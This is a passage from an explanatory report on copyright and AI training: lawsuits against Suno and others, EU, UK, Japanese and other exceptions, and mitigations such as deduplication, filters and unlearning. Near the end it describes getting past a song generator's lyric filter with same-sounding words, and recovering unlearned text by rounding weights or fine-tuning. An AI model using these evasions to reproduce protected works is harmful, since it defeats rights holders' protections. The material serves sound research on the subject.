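To assess lost license fees, an examiner can collect signed agreements, price lists and the developer's correspondence with rights holders. The agreements should cover the same kind of use, because a fee for access to a news archive, for instance, may pay for fast delivery and clean formatting as well as permission to train.

### Where the main cases stand in December 2026

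The major labels sued Suno in federal court in Massachusetts in June 2024, and Warner has since settled. The remaining claims concern 560 recordings. When Universal and Sony wanted to add many more, Judge F. Dennis Saylor said the additional recordings belonged in a parallel case, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). The two labels filed that case in September over 60,202 recordings. Campbell reports that they allege Suno found a roundabout way to train its newest models on unlicensed music.

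Suno's defenses in the second case are fair use and copyright misuse, PayAuthors reports. Misuse is the claim that an owner is using its copyright to gain control over something that copyright does not cover. If the labels won on every recording, damages would be at most $84 million in the first case. In the second, they would be at least $45 million and could exceed $9 billion.

PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) sets out the timetable. On 30 October, Suno asked Saylor to pause the second case until he rules on fair use in the first. It argued that this ruling might settle whether its training was fair and whether the labels can rely on market dilution. In the first case, the parties' first expert reports are due on 28 January 2027. The deadline for motions that could decide that case without a trial is 22 June 2027, so a ruling on fair use is unlikely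 before the second half of that year.

Suno could win on fair use for training and still owe damages for how it got the audio. The labels also claim that it bypassed YouTube's "rolling cipher", a technical measure that makes streams harder to download. US law bans bypassing some protections of this kind, but Suno disputes that the ban covers this one. Several US courts have held that fair use is no defense to such a claim. Canadian news publishers made a similar claim when they sued Anthropic in October, according to Mills.

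The lawsuits against OpenAI, which include claims by authors and by *The New York Times*, may produce a fair use ruling sooner. In September they were approaching the stage where Judge Stein can decide issues without a trial. He will have the arguments about market dilution that Chhabria lacked. The film studios' case against Midjourney is further behind.

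## Judging the exceptions outside the United States

Fair use has no fixed list of permitted purposes, so US courts can apply it to a technology that lawmakers never considered. Most other countries write their exceptions into statute one by one, and a developer has to show that its copying fits the wording of one of them. The exceptions that matter most for training cover text and data mining, which means copying works to analyze them by computer. A company in Japan can usually rely on such an exception without getting permission. A company in the EU can do the same unless the rights holder has opted out. In the UK the exception covers only non-commercial research, so a commercial developer can't use it.

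### The EU's two mining exceptions

Both exceptions come from the EU's 2019 copyright directive, and member states have written them into their own laws.

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Research organizations, and institutions such as libraries and museums | Anyone, including companies |
| Purpose | Scientific research | Any |
| Access to the works | Must be lawful | Must be lawful |
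| Can rights holders opt out? | No | Yes |
| Can a contract forbid the mining? | No | Yes |
| How long the user may keep the copies | As long as the research needs them, in secure storage | As long as the mining needs them |

A research organization must be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public mission that a member state recognizes. A company with decisive influence over the organization must not get preferential access to its results.

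The time limit in Article 4 could matter to developers that build archives. A developer that kept a permanent library of books in the EU, as Anthropic did in the United States, would struggle to explain why mining still required the copies it had decided not to train on.

Both exceptions allow people to make copies but not to pass them on to the public, so neither covers a chatbot provider when its system shows users a protected poem.

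### Whether training counts as mining

The directive defines mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. Training easily fits this definition, because a language model's weights reflect correlations between tokens, such as which tend to follow which others. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting Article 4 opt-outs, which would make little sense if Article 4 had nothing to do with training.

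Stober and Dornis argue that generative training differs fundamentally from mining. A researcher who mines a million medical papers for side effects needs only the facts in them, whereas the developer of a generative model needs the wording, because the model has to produce similar text. Opponents of the broad reading add that lawmakers did not have generative models in mind in 2019, and that the AI Act could not retroactively broaden the earlier directive.

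Another argument relies on the three-step test, a rule of international and EU copyright law. An exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably harm the rights holder's legitimate interests. On this argument, an exception that covers training a music generator fails the second step if people play the generator's songs instead of the ones it was trained on.

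The definition's wording favors developers, since it does not restrict what anyone may do with the information. The three-step argument is close to the American theory of market dilution, but EU rights holders can opt out, which makes it harder to call the harm unreasonable. The opt-out does not help people who did not know they had to object when developers collected their works. Verfassungsblog (2025), a legal blog, notes that scholars still dispute whether the exceptions apply to generative training at all.

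### Kneschke v. LAION

The Hamburg courts have considered an earlier stage, the making of a dataset. Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, sued LAION, the non-profit association that made the public image dataset LAION-5B. According to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, the dataset contains more than 5.85 billion image-text pairs, and LAION had downloaded one of Kneschke's photographs from a stock agency's website. The site's terms prohibited using the images for "automated programs", according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark decision by the District Court of Hamburg*.

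LAION downloaded the photograph so that software could check whether it matched its caption. Freshfields' *AI training copyright part 2* lists three defenses that LAION raised: the copy was only temporary, it was made for data mining, and the photographer had implicitly consented.

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim on 27 September 2024. It found that LAION had copied the photograph but could rely on the German version of Article 3. The court reasoned that creating a dataset to give away free of charge is non-commercial, even if companies later use it (English text of the judgment in Pesch, *The case of LAION*, 2025). The Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025 (Technology's Legal Edge, *Robert Kneschke v LAION*, 2025). The appeal judges also accepted the research exception, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher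 Regional Court Hamburg)*.

Rights holders cannot opt out of Article 3, so that finding was enough for LAION to win. The appeal judges also held that Kneschke's opt-out was invalid because machines could not read it, according to *German photographer loses appeal; court rules Laion's scraping met copyright rules* (Westphal and Preiss, 2025). The lower court had suggested, without deciding the point, that an objection in plain language might be enough because AI can now understand one. The appeal judges instead looked at the technology available when LAION made its copy in 2021.

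heise online's *AI Training* reports that Kneschke was allowed to take the case to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and Hogan Lovells lists it as pending there.

LAION's success does not protect companies that train on its dataset. The dataset consists of links, so a company has to download the pictures again, and each download is a new copy. A company building a commercial image generator has to rely on Article 4 for those copies and respect any valid opt-outs in force when it makes them.

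### The opinion in Like Company v. Google

*Like Company v. Google* is the first generative AI case before the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. Advocates general independently propose a solution before the judges decide.

Like Company runs Hungarian news websites. It says that Google trained the models behind its Gemini chatbot on their articles, and that Gemini reproduced the articles in its answers. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the company relies on a related right that EU law gives press publishers over the online use of their publications, not on copyright in the articles. A court in Budapest asked the Court of Justice four questions, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

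Szpunar advises the judges not to answer the training questions, because he considers them hypothetical. *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the opinion, gives his two reasons: nobody has shown that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and training is not an "online use" of a press publication, the only kind of use the publishers' right covers. The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, had already said that the facts in the Hungarian court's request were unclear and urged caution.

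*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) discusses training for completeness. Szpunar warns that some of his views on the hypothetical matters are provisional and that he may refine them in future cases. In general, he thinks that Article 4 permits developers to train language models on protected works and that the three-step test does not require a different reading.

*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the two limits that Szpunar sets. Developers must have lawful access, so they may not take works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or get around technical protection. They must also respect opt-outs. The access requirement is closer to Judge Alsup's view of pirated books than to Judge Chhabria's, because the source of a file can rule out the exception whatever the developer later does with it.

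Like Company argued that training falls outside the mining exception because it causes economic harm and does not serve scientific research, according to the law firm William Fry. The research argument applies only to Article 3, since Article 4 allows mining for any purpose.

Szpunar points rights holders to the training summaries that the AI Act requires as a way to check whether a developer has respected an opt-out, but most summaries published so far are too vague for this.

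The opinion also deals with the trained model and with training outside the EU, but only in the part about hypothetical matters. If the judges agree that the training questions are inadmissible, they will not rule on any of this. National courts could still cite Szpunar's reasoning, but it would not bind them.

The Court of Justice has not decided the case or set a date for its judgment. The judges have only begun their deliberations. They often follow an advocate general's opinion, but it does not bind them.

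### Chatbots that retrieve articles

Szpunar wants the judges to concentrate on the chatbot's answers. When a user asks about the news, Gemini can search the web, fetch articles and write an answer from them, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. The model then receives the article's text along with the user's question, so an answer that closely matches the article is not evidence that the model memorized it.

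In his view, Google can infringe the publishers' right in two situations:

- **Unlawful access.** The chatbot gets around a paywall or an effective technical barrier to scraping.
- **Recognizable expression.** The answer reuses the article's form of expression so closely that the user no longer needs to read the article.

Anyone may report the facts in an article, but rewording it does not always avoid infringement. Google would also commit a separate infringement, making the articles available to the public, if their expression was systematically recognizable in answers about them. A provider is responsible if such uses are part of its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them.

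The example that Like Company gave would probably fail this test. One of its websites had reported that a Hungarian singer wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When asked for a summary, Gemini described a special pool, gave its measurements and mentioned critics of the plan, none of which was in the article. Google could hardly have copied the article's expression in passages that Gemini made up, although a false summary may harm a publisher in other ways.

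Google argued that publishers who leave articles freely accessible have implicitly agreed to let its chatbot use them. Szpunar disagrees, partly because Google uses the same bots for its search engine and its chatbot. A publisher that blocks them may lose its place in search results, so one that leaves its site open has not freely agreed to the chatbot's use of it.

In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) argues that the same fact undermines another part of the opinion. Szpunar says his rules would leave publishers in a strong bargaining position because chatbots need news articles. But a publisher that refuses access may lose most of its readers, while Google can base its answers on another publisher's article. Schrepel counts 34 passages in which Szpunar makes assumptions about the market, of which 18 have no source and none cites a competition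 authority.

This objection is strong for general news, which many outlets report, and weaker for a publisher with exclusive material. It reduces the chance that publishers could use Szpunar's legal test to negotiate fees, but it does not affect the test itself.

### What makes an opt-out valid

For works on the internet, Article 4 calls for a machine-readable opt-out. The usual tool is robots.txt, a text file that lists the parts of a website that automated crawlers should not visit. Szpunar accepts it, along with Google-Extended, a setting in that file that lets a site refuse the use of its pages for Google's AI models. He would also accept an objection in a website's terms of use if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

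This is compatible with the Hamburg ruling if the test depends on the technology of the time. In that case, the same sentence in a website's terms could have been useless in 2021 and valid in 2026. An examiner therefore needs the date of each download and an archived copy of the website's terms and robots.txt from that date.

Creative Commons, which publishes free licenses for creative works, responded to an EU consultation in October 2026 with *Key Issues* (2026). It complained that opt-outs have no agreed standard and that existing tools such as robots.txt are not respected as they should be, and it proposed a common standard and an EU registry. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy paper funded by Meta, defends the opt-out system as a compromise but wants objections to be standardized and machine-readable. Cornelißen reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to honor a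 shared robots.txt signal against training, though the signal does not cover retrieval by chatbots.

Even if every developer obeyed robots.txt, some copies of a work would remain unprotected, because the file applies to a website and not to a work. A songwriter can block crawlers on her own site but cannot edit the file on YouTube or on a fan site that posts her lyrics. A registry could solve this if developers could reliably match the files they collect with the works on the list.

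### GEMA v. Suno and the limits of the exception

The Munich court's July 2026 ruling against the music generator Suno shows how a developer can lose in Europe even if training generally counts as mining. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* names five of the six songs in the case: "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin", "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young". Henneberg's *GEMA vs. the AI Titans (Suno.ai & OpenAI)* (2026) describes a March hearing at which the court played these five and the sixth, "Mambo No. 5", each followed by Suno's version.

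GEMA, the collecting society, had generated these versions by entering each song's original lyrics, its title and a musical style. CMS's *GEMA v. Suno* notes that the prompts did not specify melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement, so a matching melody must have come from another source.

Suno replied that the songs were not protected or not recognizable in the outputs, that its model stored only mathematical patterns, and that the outputs were mainly the result of GEMA's prompts. The last point has some merit, because lyrics influence the rhythm and length of a melody's phrases. GEMA could measure that influence with a negative control, by prompting the model with the lyrics of songs released after it was trained. Still, lyrics alone seem unlikely to lead a model to the tunes of several well-known songs.

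As in GEMA's earlier case against OpenAI, the court held that the mining exception does not cover songs that remain in the weights.

Szpunar's general approval of training does not necessarily contradict that result. A court could accept that Article 4 covers the training of most models and still refuse to apply it to works that a model has memorized. Suno would also have trouble with his first limit, because the Munich court found that the company had bypassed YouTube's protection against downloading. A developer could avoid both problems by obtaining songs lawfully and preventing its model from memorizing them.

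Music Business Worldwide's *Suno loses copyright infringement lawsuit brought by GEMA in Germany* reports that the court has ordered Suno to pay damages but has not yet set the amount, and that Suno can appeal.

### The United Kingdom

The UK's text and data mining exception, section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act, lets a person with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis if the sole purpose is non-commercial research. Contracts cannot override this exception. The UK has no equivalent of the EU's Article 4 for commercial developers, so a company that trains a model there on unlicensed works in order to sell access to the model would probably infringe.

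In December 2024 the government proposed a broader exception modeled on the EU's, with an opt-out for rights holders. Musicians, authors and other creators campaigned against it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then required the government to report on copyright and AI. In that report, published in March 2026, the government said it no longer had a preferred option. Section 29A has not changed.

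The strict rule helps rights holders only if the copying took place in the UK, which Getty could not show for the training of Stable Diffusion.

### Japan

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, in force since 2019, lets anyone use a work to the extent necessary for purposes other than enjoying the thoughts or feelings expressed in it or letting others enjoy them. The article lists data analysis as an example. The exception covers commercial use, and rights holders have no formal way to opt out. The exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests.

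Enjoyment here means reading a novel, listening to a song or looking at a picture for what it expresses. A company that trains a general model on millions of novels to learn the patterns of language does not use them for this purpose. But Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs said in 2024 guidance that the exception does not apply when a developer fine-tunes a model on a small set of pictures so that it will reproduce their creative expression, because the developer then also intends people to enjoy that expression.

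Selling works as data can also bring them outside the exception. Suppose a newspaper sells its archive as a database for computer analysis. A developer that copied the database without paying would take what the newspaper is selling, which the agency's guidance treats as a clear case of unreasonable harm. The guidance does not count every lost license fee as unreasonable harm, because copyright owners could then defeat the exception just by wanting to be paid for training. Judge Chhabria gave a similar reason for refusing to count such fees in *Kadrey v. Meta*.

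Article 30-4 does not excuse infringing outputs. A Japanese court would ask whether an output resembles the protected expression of an earlier work and was based on it. If the work was in the training set, that helps to show that the output was based on it.

### Australia and India

Australia's government ruled out a text and data mining exception in October 2025, although some technology companies had hoped the country would follow Japan or the EU. Australia has no general fair use rule either, so a developer that trains there usually needs a license.

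A committee of the Indian government proposed a different system in December 2025. Developers could train on any work to which they had lawful access, and would pay royalties through a central body once they earned money from their models. This would spare developers from negotiating with millions of owners, but rights holders would lose the right to refuse, including authors who did not want to contribute to a model at any price. The proposal would need legislation to take effect.

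### A model trained in one country and offered in another

Copyright is territorial, so each country's law governs the copying that happens there. A developer that trains in one country and sells in another may need a separate legal justification for each stage. Suno, for example, trained its model in the United States, as Pinsent Masons note, and the Munich court ruled against it under both US and German law. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* distinguishes the training in the United States from the storage and reproduction of the songs in Europe.

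| What Suno did | Where | Which law applies | Main excuse to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded songs and trained on them | United States | US law | Fair use |
| Stored a model containing the songs | Germany | German law | Mining exceptions |
| Supplied matching songs to users | Germany | German law | A license, or an exception for the particular output |

A court can apply another country's law to events in that country, although Suno denied that the Munich judges had jurisdiction to assess fair use. Their ruling does not bind the federal court in Massachusetts hearing the record labels' case, so the two courts could reach opposite conclusions about whether Suno's training was lawful under US law.

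Suppose Suno had instead trained the same model in Japan and Article 30-4 had excused every copy. The German claims about the stored songs and the outputs would not change, because a Japanese exception does not apply to copies in Germany. But if the model had memorized none of the songs and its outputs resembled none of them, GEMA would have no copy in Germany to sue over. Tests for memorization matter most when the training was lawful abroad or the rights holder cannot challenge it.

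Quintais (2025) explains in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* that the EU's AI Act covers any model made available to users in the EU and is also meant to reach training done elsewhere. The Act's preamble says that developers should respect EU opt-outs wherever they train. The AI Office can enforce the Act's duties with fines, but the Act does not make training in California an infringement of German copyright. A songwriter who wants damages for that training still needs a claim under US law.

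According to DLA Piper's *Can AI training result in copyright infringement* (2026), a rights holder may be able to sue in China over training that took place abroad, as long as Chinese copyright protects the works. Chinese authorities can also act against a provider that offers a model in China if the model does not comply with Chinese law, including copyright law.

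## Reducing the risk of copying when building a model

A developer who has permission for every work in the training set doesn't need to rely on fair use or a text and data mining exception. But permission is expensive and hard to verify, and a model can memorize a licensed song as easily as an unlicensed one, so developers also try to limit what the model stores and what it outputs. Copies can exist in the training set, the model and its output, and each measure affects only some of these.

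| Measure | File in the training set | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed or openly licensed data | Lawful if the license covers training | Can still store works | Can still copy works |
| Removing duplicates | One copy remains and still needs a legal basis | Store fewer works | Fewer copies |
| Steering generation away from training examples | No effect | No effect | Fewer copies |
| Output filters | No effect | No effect | Block the matches they recognize |
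| Unlearning | No effect | Weakens or hides a work, often incompletely | Fewer copies in ordinary use |
| Near access-freeness | No effect | No effect | Limits the chance of a copy |

### Licensed catalogs

Meta trained MusicGen on about 20,000 hours of licensed music and named its sources. Few developers do this. In Modrzejewski and colleagues' comparison tables, 43 of 105 entries on music systems list only undisclosed, in-house or web-collected data, and 20 list licensed or Creative Commons data.

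*Stable Audio 3* (Evans, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes three models that generate instrumental music and sound effects. The training data combines 806,284 files licensed from the AudioSparx catalog with Creative Commons recordings from Freesound, a site where people share sounds. The developers' claim that artists can use the models "without legal concerns" is too strong. A license can make the training copies lawful, but a user who publishes a near-copy of a catalog track may need a separate license from its owner. The tests on MusicGen found signs of memorization even though its training music was licensed.

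A record label's license may cover recordings but not compositions, and permission to train a model may not include permission to publish weights that contain a song.

A company may announce a licensing deal without disclosing many details. Suno released version 6 of its music generator in September 2026, naming Warner, BMG and Believe as partners. Its chief product officer said that the model learned from licensed data, user data and the company's accumulated experience. Boisvert reports that neither Suno nor Warner disclosed how many songs Warner supplied or whether artists could opt out. A separate feature, which lets users play with licensed songs directly, reportedly includes only artists who opted in.

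葉 (2026) reports in *唱片巨頭再告 Suno AI 侵權 批其新模型為「毒樹之果」* that Universal and Sony call version 6 of Suno's model the fruit of a poisonous tree. They allege that Suno built its earlier models by copying the labels' recordings, then trained version 6 on data from users' interactions with those models, and that this launders the infringement. No court has ruled on the claim, but it is technically plausible. If an earlier model had memorized a melody, its outputs could carry that melody into a new training set that did not include the original recording. A builder who trains on generated music should therefore record which model made it and what that model was trained on.

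A deal with a label may also leave the musicians' claims unresolved. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians took action against Universal, Atlantic and Warner companies. The union alleges that the companies licensed recordings to Suno and Udio without notifying it or paying the musicians as their agreement required.

### Open-license collections

Developers who can't afford to license a catalog can use works whose owners have licensed them to everyone. *The Internet Archive Music Dataset* (Stamatiadis, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public set of music with captions. The set contains about 34,800 hours of audio from 548,000 files, cut into 4.1 million captioned 30-second segments.

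PDMX is a collection of 254,000 musical scores that are in the public domain or under CC-0, a Creative Commons tool for giving up copyright. Models trained on it learn from notes rather than sound.

*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) introduced eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. The team that built the image model CommonCanvas collected about 70 million Creative Commons photographs and used another program to caption them.

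An open license usually has conditions. Some Creative Commons licenses forbid commercial use, and some forbid sharing altered versions. Stamatiadis and colleagues excluded works whose license forbids both, reasoning that training a generative model might count as altering them. They kept some other works whose licenses forbid commercial use, so a company would have to filter the dataset again. Most Creative Commons licenses also require credit to the author, and there is no obvious way to give it when a model blends many works.

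### Wrong license labels

Anyone with an account can upload a recording to the Internet Archive and declare it free to use, whether or not they own it. Stamatiadis and colleagues accepted a recording if it had a link to a suitable license or if the words "creative commons" appeared anywhere in its description. They would therefore also have accepted a recording whose description said it was not under a Creative Commons license.

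To catch errors, they compared artists and titles with MusicBrainz, a public music database. If the matching composition had an ISWC, an international code for registered musical works, they flagged the file as very likely copyrighted. If only other works by the same artist had codes, they marked the file as possibly mislabeled. Files with no reliable match kept the uploader's label, so the check rarely helps with obscure songs or uploads with false titles. A model builder still has to decide whether to remove the flagged files.

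Scores can be mislabeled too. *Does Notation Matter?* (Poltronieri, Spanio and colleagues, 2026) used a part of PDMX that includes pop, rock and soundtracks. Someone who arranges a recent film theme for piano can give away the rights in the arrangement but not in the theme, so scores in these genres need more careful checking.

To screen the Freesound recordings, Stable Audio 3's developers first used a sound-labeling program to find recordings that seemed to contain music. An outside content-detection company then checked these recordings for copyrighted material, and the developers removed whatever it identified. They had used the same procedure for the earlier Stable Audio Open, where most of the removed items were field recordings with copyrighted music playing in the background. Someone who recorded a street scene may have labeled it honestly without thinking about the song coming from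 a shop.

*Stable Audio Open* describes a different check for the recordings from the Free Music Archive. The developers searched a large database of copyrighted music for matching titles and other details, and people reviewed the possible matches. After both checks, the dataset contained 486,492 recordings, or 7,300 hours. Such screening can still fail if the sound labeler misses faint music or if the song is not in the detection service's database.

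### What restricting the data costs

The best evidence on how open licensing affects a model's quality comes from text. The Common Pile trained two language models with seven billion weights each on openly licensed text, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. At that scale, both performed about as well as models trained on the same amount of unlicensed text.

The Common Pile result doesn't show that there is enough openly licensed text to train a leading language model. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 4 models were trained on up to 40 trillion tokens, 20 times as many as the larger Common Pile model.

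Image models may need less training data. The CommonCanvas paper reported that people rated its model's pictures about as highly as those of Stable Diffusion 2, which was trained on a much larger web collection. However, current image generators are far better than Stable Diffusion 2.

The gap in quantity is larger in music. Qwen-Music's developers report using more than five million hours of training audio but don't say where it came from. That is over 140 times the size of the Internet Archive dataset and 250 times what MusicGen used. Evans and colleagues report that Stable Audio 3 performs better than other open models on instrumental music and sounds, but it does not generate songs with vocals. Modrzejewski and colleagues note that without a controlled comparison, nobody can tell how much of any difference in quality comes from licensing, because the systems also differ in design and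 size.

Training on less data can produce a better model. The PDMX dataset contains 254,000 musical scores. Removing duplicates leaves 102,000, and keeping only those with user ratings leaves 13,000. Poltronieri and colleagues chose the set of 13,000 because, in earlier tests, models trained on it beat those trained on the larger versions on statistical measures and in listeners' preferences. Those models had only about 20 million weights, and a larger model might have made better use of the additional scores.

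### Removing duplicates

Models memorize repeated works more often, so most developers remove duplicates before training. *Merlin* (2026) summarizes the main experiment, in which Katherine Lee and colleagues deleted repeated passages from the training text and reduced verbatim memorization about tenfold. Deduplication is one of the few protections that don't lower a model's quality. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, reports that it has improved performance.

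Finding exact duplicates is easy. To find near-duplicates, a common method breaks each text into overlapping runs of five tokens and calculates

similarity = runs found in both texts / runs found in either text

*Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) uses a similarity cutoff of 0.8. Suppose two copies of a lyric each contain 200 different runs and share 180 of them. Their similarity is 180/220, or 0.82, so the program removes one copy. Now suppose the copies differ in ten widely spaced tokens. Each difference changes five runs, so the copies share only 150, and their similarity falls to 150/250, or 0.6. Both copies stay in the training set, although about 95% of their tokens are the same.

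Copies that escape in this way still add to memorization. Igor Shilov, Matthieu Meeus and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye found that near-duplicates add about 0.8 times as much as exact ones, so ten slightly different versions of a lyric would have roughly the effect of eight identical ones.

Overlaps shorter than an exact duplicate can also contribute to copying. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports an experiment with email addresses, none of which appeared in exact duplicates. As training continued, models began to reproduce 177 of these addresses. When the researchers deleted the newly added text that contained the same names and repeated that stage of training, the models reproduced only 10 of the 177.

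A famous novel is harder to isolate than an email address because reviews, fan sites and study guides quote it, and those quotations remain after a builder removes every duplicate of the book. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* reports that capable models may even respond to differently worded documents with the same meaning as if they were duplicates. A program that matches words will not find such documents.

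Some memorization remains even without duplicates. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* suggests also estimating, before fine-tuning, which texts the model will memorize. Predictions that used duplicate counts scored between 0.93 and 0.999, where guessing scores 0.5. A builder could use such predictions to decide which texts to leave out, though the models tested had only 1 to 1.5 billion weights.

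The builder of an image model can also stop training before the model starts copying its training images, provided the training set is large enough that the model learns to make good pictures first.

### Steering away from training examples

Because a diffusion model works in steps, the system can check for copying while there is still time to change course. Most such systems make two predictions of the noise at each step, one with the prompt and one without it, and combine them:

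prediction used = prediction without prompt + s × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

A larger s makes the output follow the prompt more closely. With a memorized caption, that can mean following it to the training picture.

Anti-memorization guidance adds a comparison with the training set. At each step, the system estimates the finished output and finds the most similar training example. If the similarity exceeds a cutoff, the system lowers s or pushes the output away from that example. Otherwise it leaves the output alone, so most users should see no loss of quality. Modrzejewski and colleagues report that this guidance reduced copying in an open text-to-audio model.

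The method can prevent only the copying that its similarity score detects. CLAP missed nearly all the known matches in the MixAudio audit, so guidance that relied on it would probably fail to prevent most such copies. The builder also has to keep the training works, or numerical descriptions of them, for as long as the service runs. Keeping the works themselves could exceed the time limit in the EU's general mining exception.

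Guidance leaves the weights as they were. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the extra step.

### Output filters and the copies they miss

A filter checks the finished output, or each new word as the model writes it, against a list of protected works. If it finds a match, the system blocks the text or picks another word. Filters work with any type of model, and a company can add a work to the list the same day its owner complains.

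The main weakness of filters that block exact matches is that they miss near-copies. Suppose a filter applies the 37-word standard and blocks any run of that length that matches a book. If a model reproduces a 300-word page but changes every thirtieth word, no matching run is longer than 29 words. The filter lets the page through with 97% of its words intact, though a court would very likely still call it a copy. Lowering the limit to ten words would catch this page, but it would also block common phrases, short quotations and standard legal wording.

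Models produce near-copies of their training text. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) cites research by Daphne Ippolito and colleagues, who found that blocking verbatim training text does not prevent memorization and can give a "false sense of security". A model that cannot use the memorized word may choose a close substitute and then continue with the original text.

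Song generators that filter the lyrics users type in have a related problem. Modrzejewski and colleagues describe an attack that replaces the words of a protected lyric with others that sound the same. The text no longer matches the filter's list, but the model may still reproduce the memorized song's music because it has linked the song to those sounds. A filter that checks the finished audio with a version-identification model should work better.

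An image filter also has to recognize protected characters, since a new drawing of one may match no training picture.

A working filter can support a fair use defense in the United States, but it would not be enough under the Munich rulings, which also cover the model's weights.

### Unlearning

If a copyright owner objects after training, the surest remedy is to retrain the model without the work or other texts that quote it. For a large model, this can cost many millions of dollars. Unlearning methods instead adjust the trained model's weights. One approach trains the model to make the work's wording less probable. Another trains it on an altered version of the work, for example with the characters' names replaced by generic ones.

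Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich of Microsoft tried the second approach in 2023 on the Harry Potter books. In about one hour on a single graphics processor, they fine-tuned a small version of Llama 2 until it no longer completed passages from the books as they were written. Aengus Lynch and colleagues later found that the model could still answer questions about Harry Potter about as well as before. This suggests that the fine-tuning changed the model's behavior more than its knowledge, although facts about a story are not an infringing copy of it.

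Supposedly forgotten material can also come back when companies round a model's weights to save memory, as they often do. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that models treated with unlearning methods designed to preserve general performance still had 21% of the targeted knowledge on average. After the researchers rounded the weights to four bits each, the figure rose to 83%. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding largely undid the changes.

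Fine-tuning can have the same effect. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues used it to recover book text that chatbot training had suppressed. That training was not meant as unlearning, but a builder who claims to have removed a book should test whether fine-tuning brings the text back.

Lemley and Cooper propose that courts ask whether someone can get the work out with relatively little effort. Under that test, an unlearned book may still count as a copy in the weights if rounding the weights or brief fine-tuning brings it back. Unlearning also doesn't remove the book's file from the training set, so the builder must delete that separately.

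A company that only hosts its model can withdraw it. Suno has said that it will retire its earlier models as it introduces version 6.

### Near access-freeness

None of the measures so far guarantees anything about the next output. Vyas and colleagues proposed a definition that does. They compare the builder's model with a "safe" model that was trained without access to the work in question. The builder's model is near access-free if, for every work and every prompt,

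chance of an output ≤ 2ᵏ × chance of that output from the safe model

The number k is measured in bits. At k = 0 the model is no more likely than the safe model to produce any given output, and each additional bit doubles the limit.

Suppose k is 20, and the safe model has a one in a trillion chance of responding to a prompt with something substantially similar to a certain song by coincidence. Since 2²⁰ is about a million, the builder's model has at most about a one in a million chance of doing so. If users entered ten million such prompts, they could expect at most about ten substantially similar outputs.

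To build such a model, the developer splits the training set in two, so that each work is in only one half, and trains a model on each half. For any work, one of the two models was not trained on it and serves as the safe model. The final system gives each possible output the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then scales these probabilities up so that they add to 100%.

Vyas and colleagues give an example in which each model reproduces one memorized work half the time and otherwise behaves like the other model. Neither can produce the other's memorized work, so for each work, the smaller of the two models' probabilities is zero. The combined system therefore never outputs either work, and k is only 1.

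They also tested a simpler version that keeps an ordinary model and rejects any output that this model is more than 2^k times as likely to produce as one of the models trained on half the data. They added many copies of two pictures to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, until the copies made up about 2% of the set. With k set to 500, the system rejected 3.5% of its outputs, and none of 2,000 pictures it produced was a copy.

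The researchers estimate that the safe model's chance of producing one particular picture exactly is around 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, which remains negligible even when multiplied by the guarantee's factor of 2⁵⁰⁰. The estimate does not cover the chance of producing one of the many slightly different pictures that would also be substantially similar.

### Objections to the guarantee

The protection is weakest where one of the two models has memorized a work. Suppose one model gives the next word of a memorized passage a 99% chance and the other gives it 10%. If the smaller probabilities of all other words total 1%, rescaling raises the memorized word from 10% to 10/11, or about 91%. Over 50 such words, the chance of the whole passage is about 0.9%. The first model alone would give it a 61% chance, but 0.9% is still high enough for an extraction test to count the passage as memorized. The formula still holds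 because k for the passage has grown to about 159 bits.

Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that the problem can be worse. He constructs a training procedure whose model stores each work under a description of its ideas. When a user enters that description, the half-model that has the work returns it with certainty. The smaller of the two half-models' probabilities is therefore zero for every other output, and rescaling gives the work a 100% chance. The user has reproduced it verbatim without knowing any of its protected expression. Nobody would build such a model by accident, and Cohen accepts that the method may work well in many ordinary cases. His proof shows only that the definition does not rule out copying.

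Fixing k in advance for all prompts does not solve this, because the limit applies to each prompt separately. At k = 0.1, a model may give one of two otherwise equally likely answers up to 53.6% of the time. A malicious developer could use that bias to encode one binary digit of a book, and a user could read the digit by repeating the prompt often enough. Other prompts would reveal the remaining digits.

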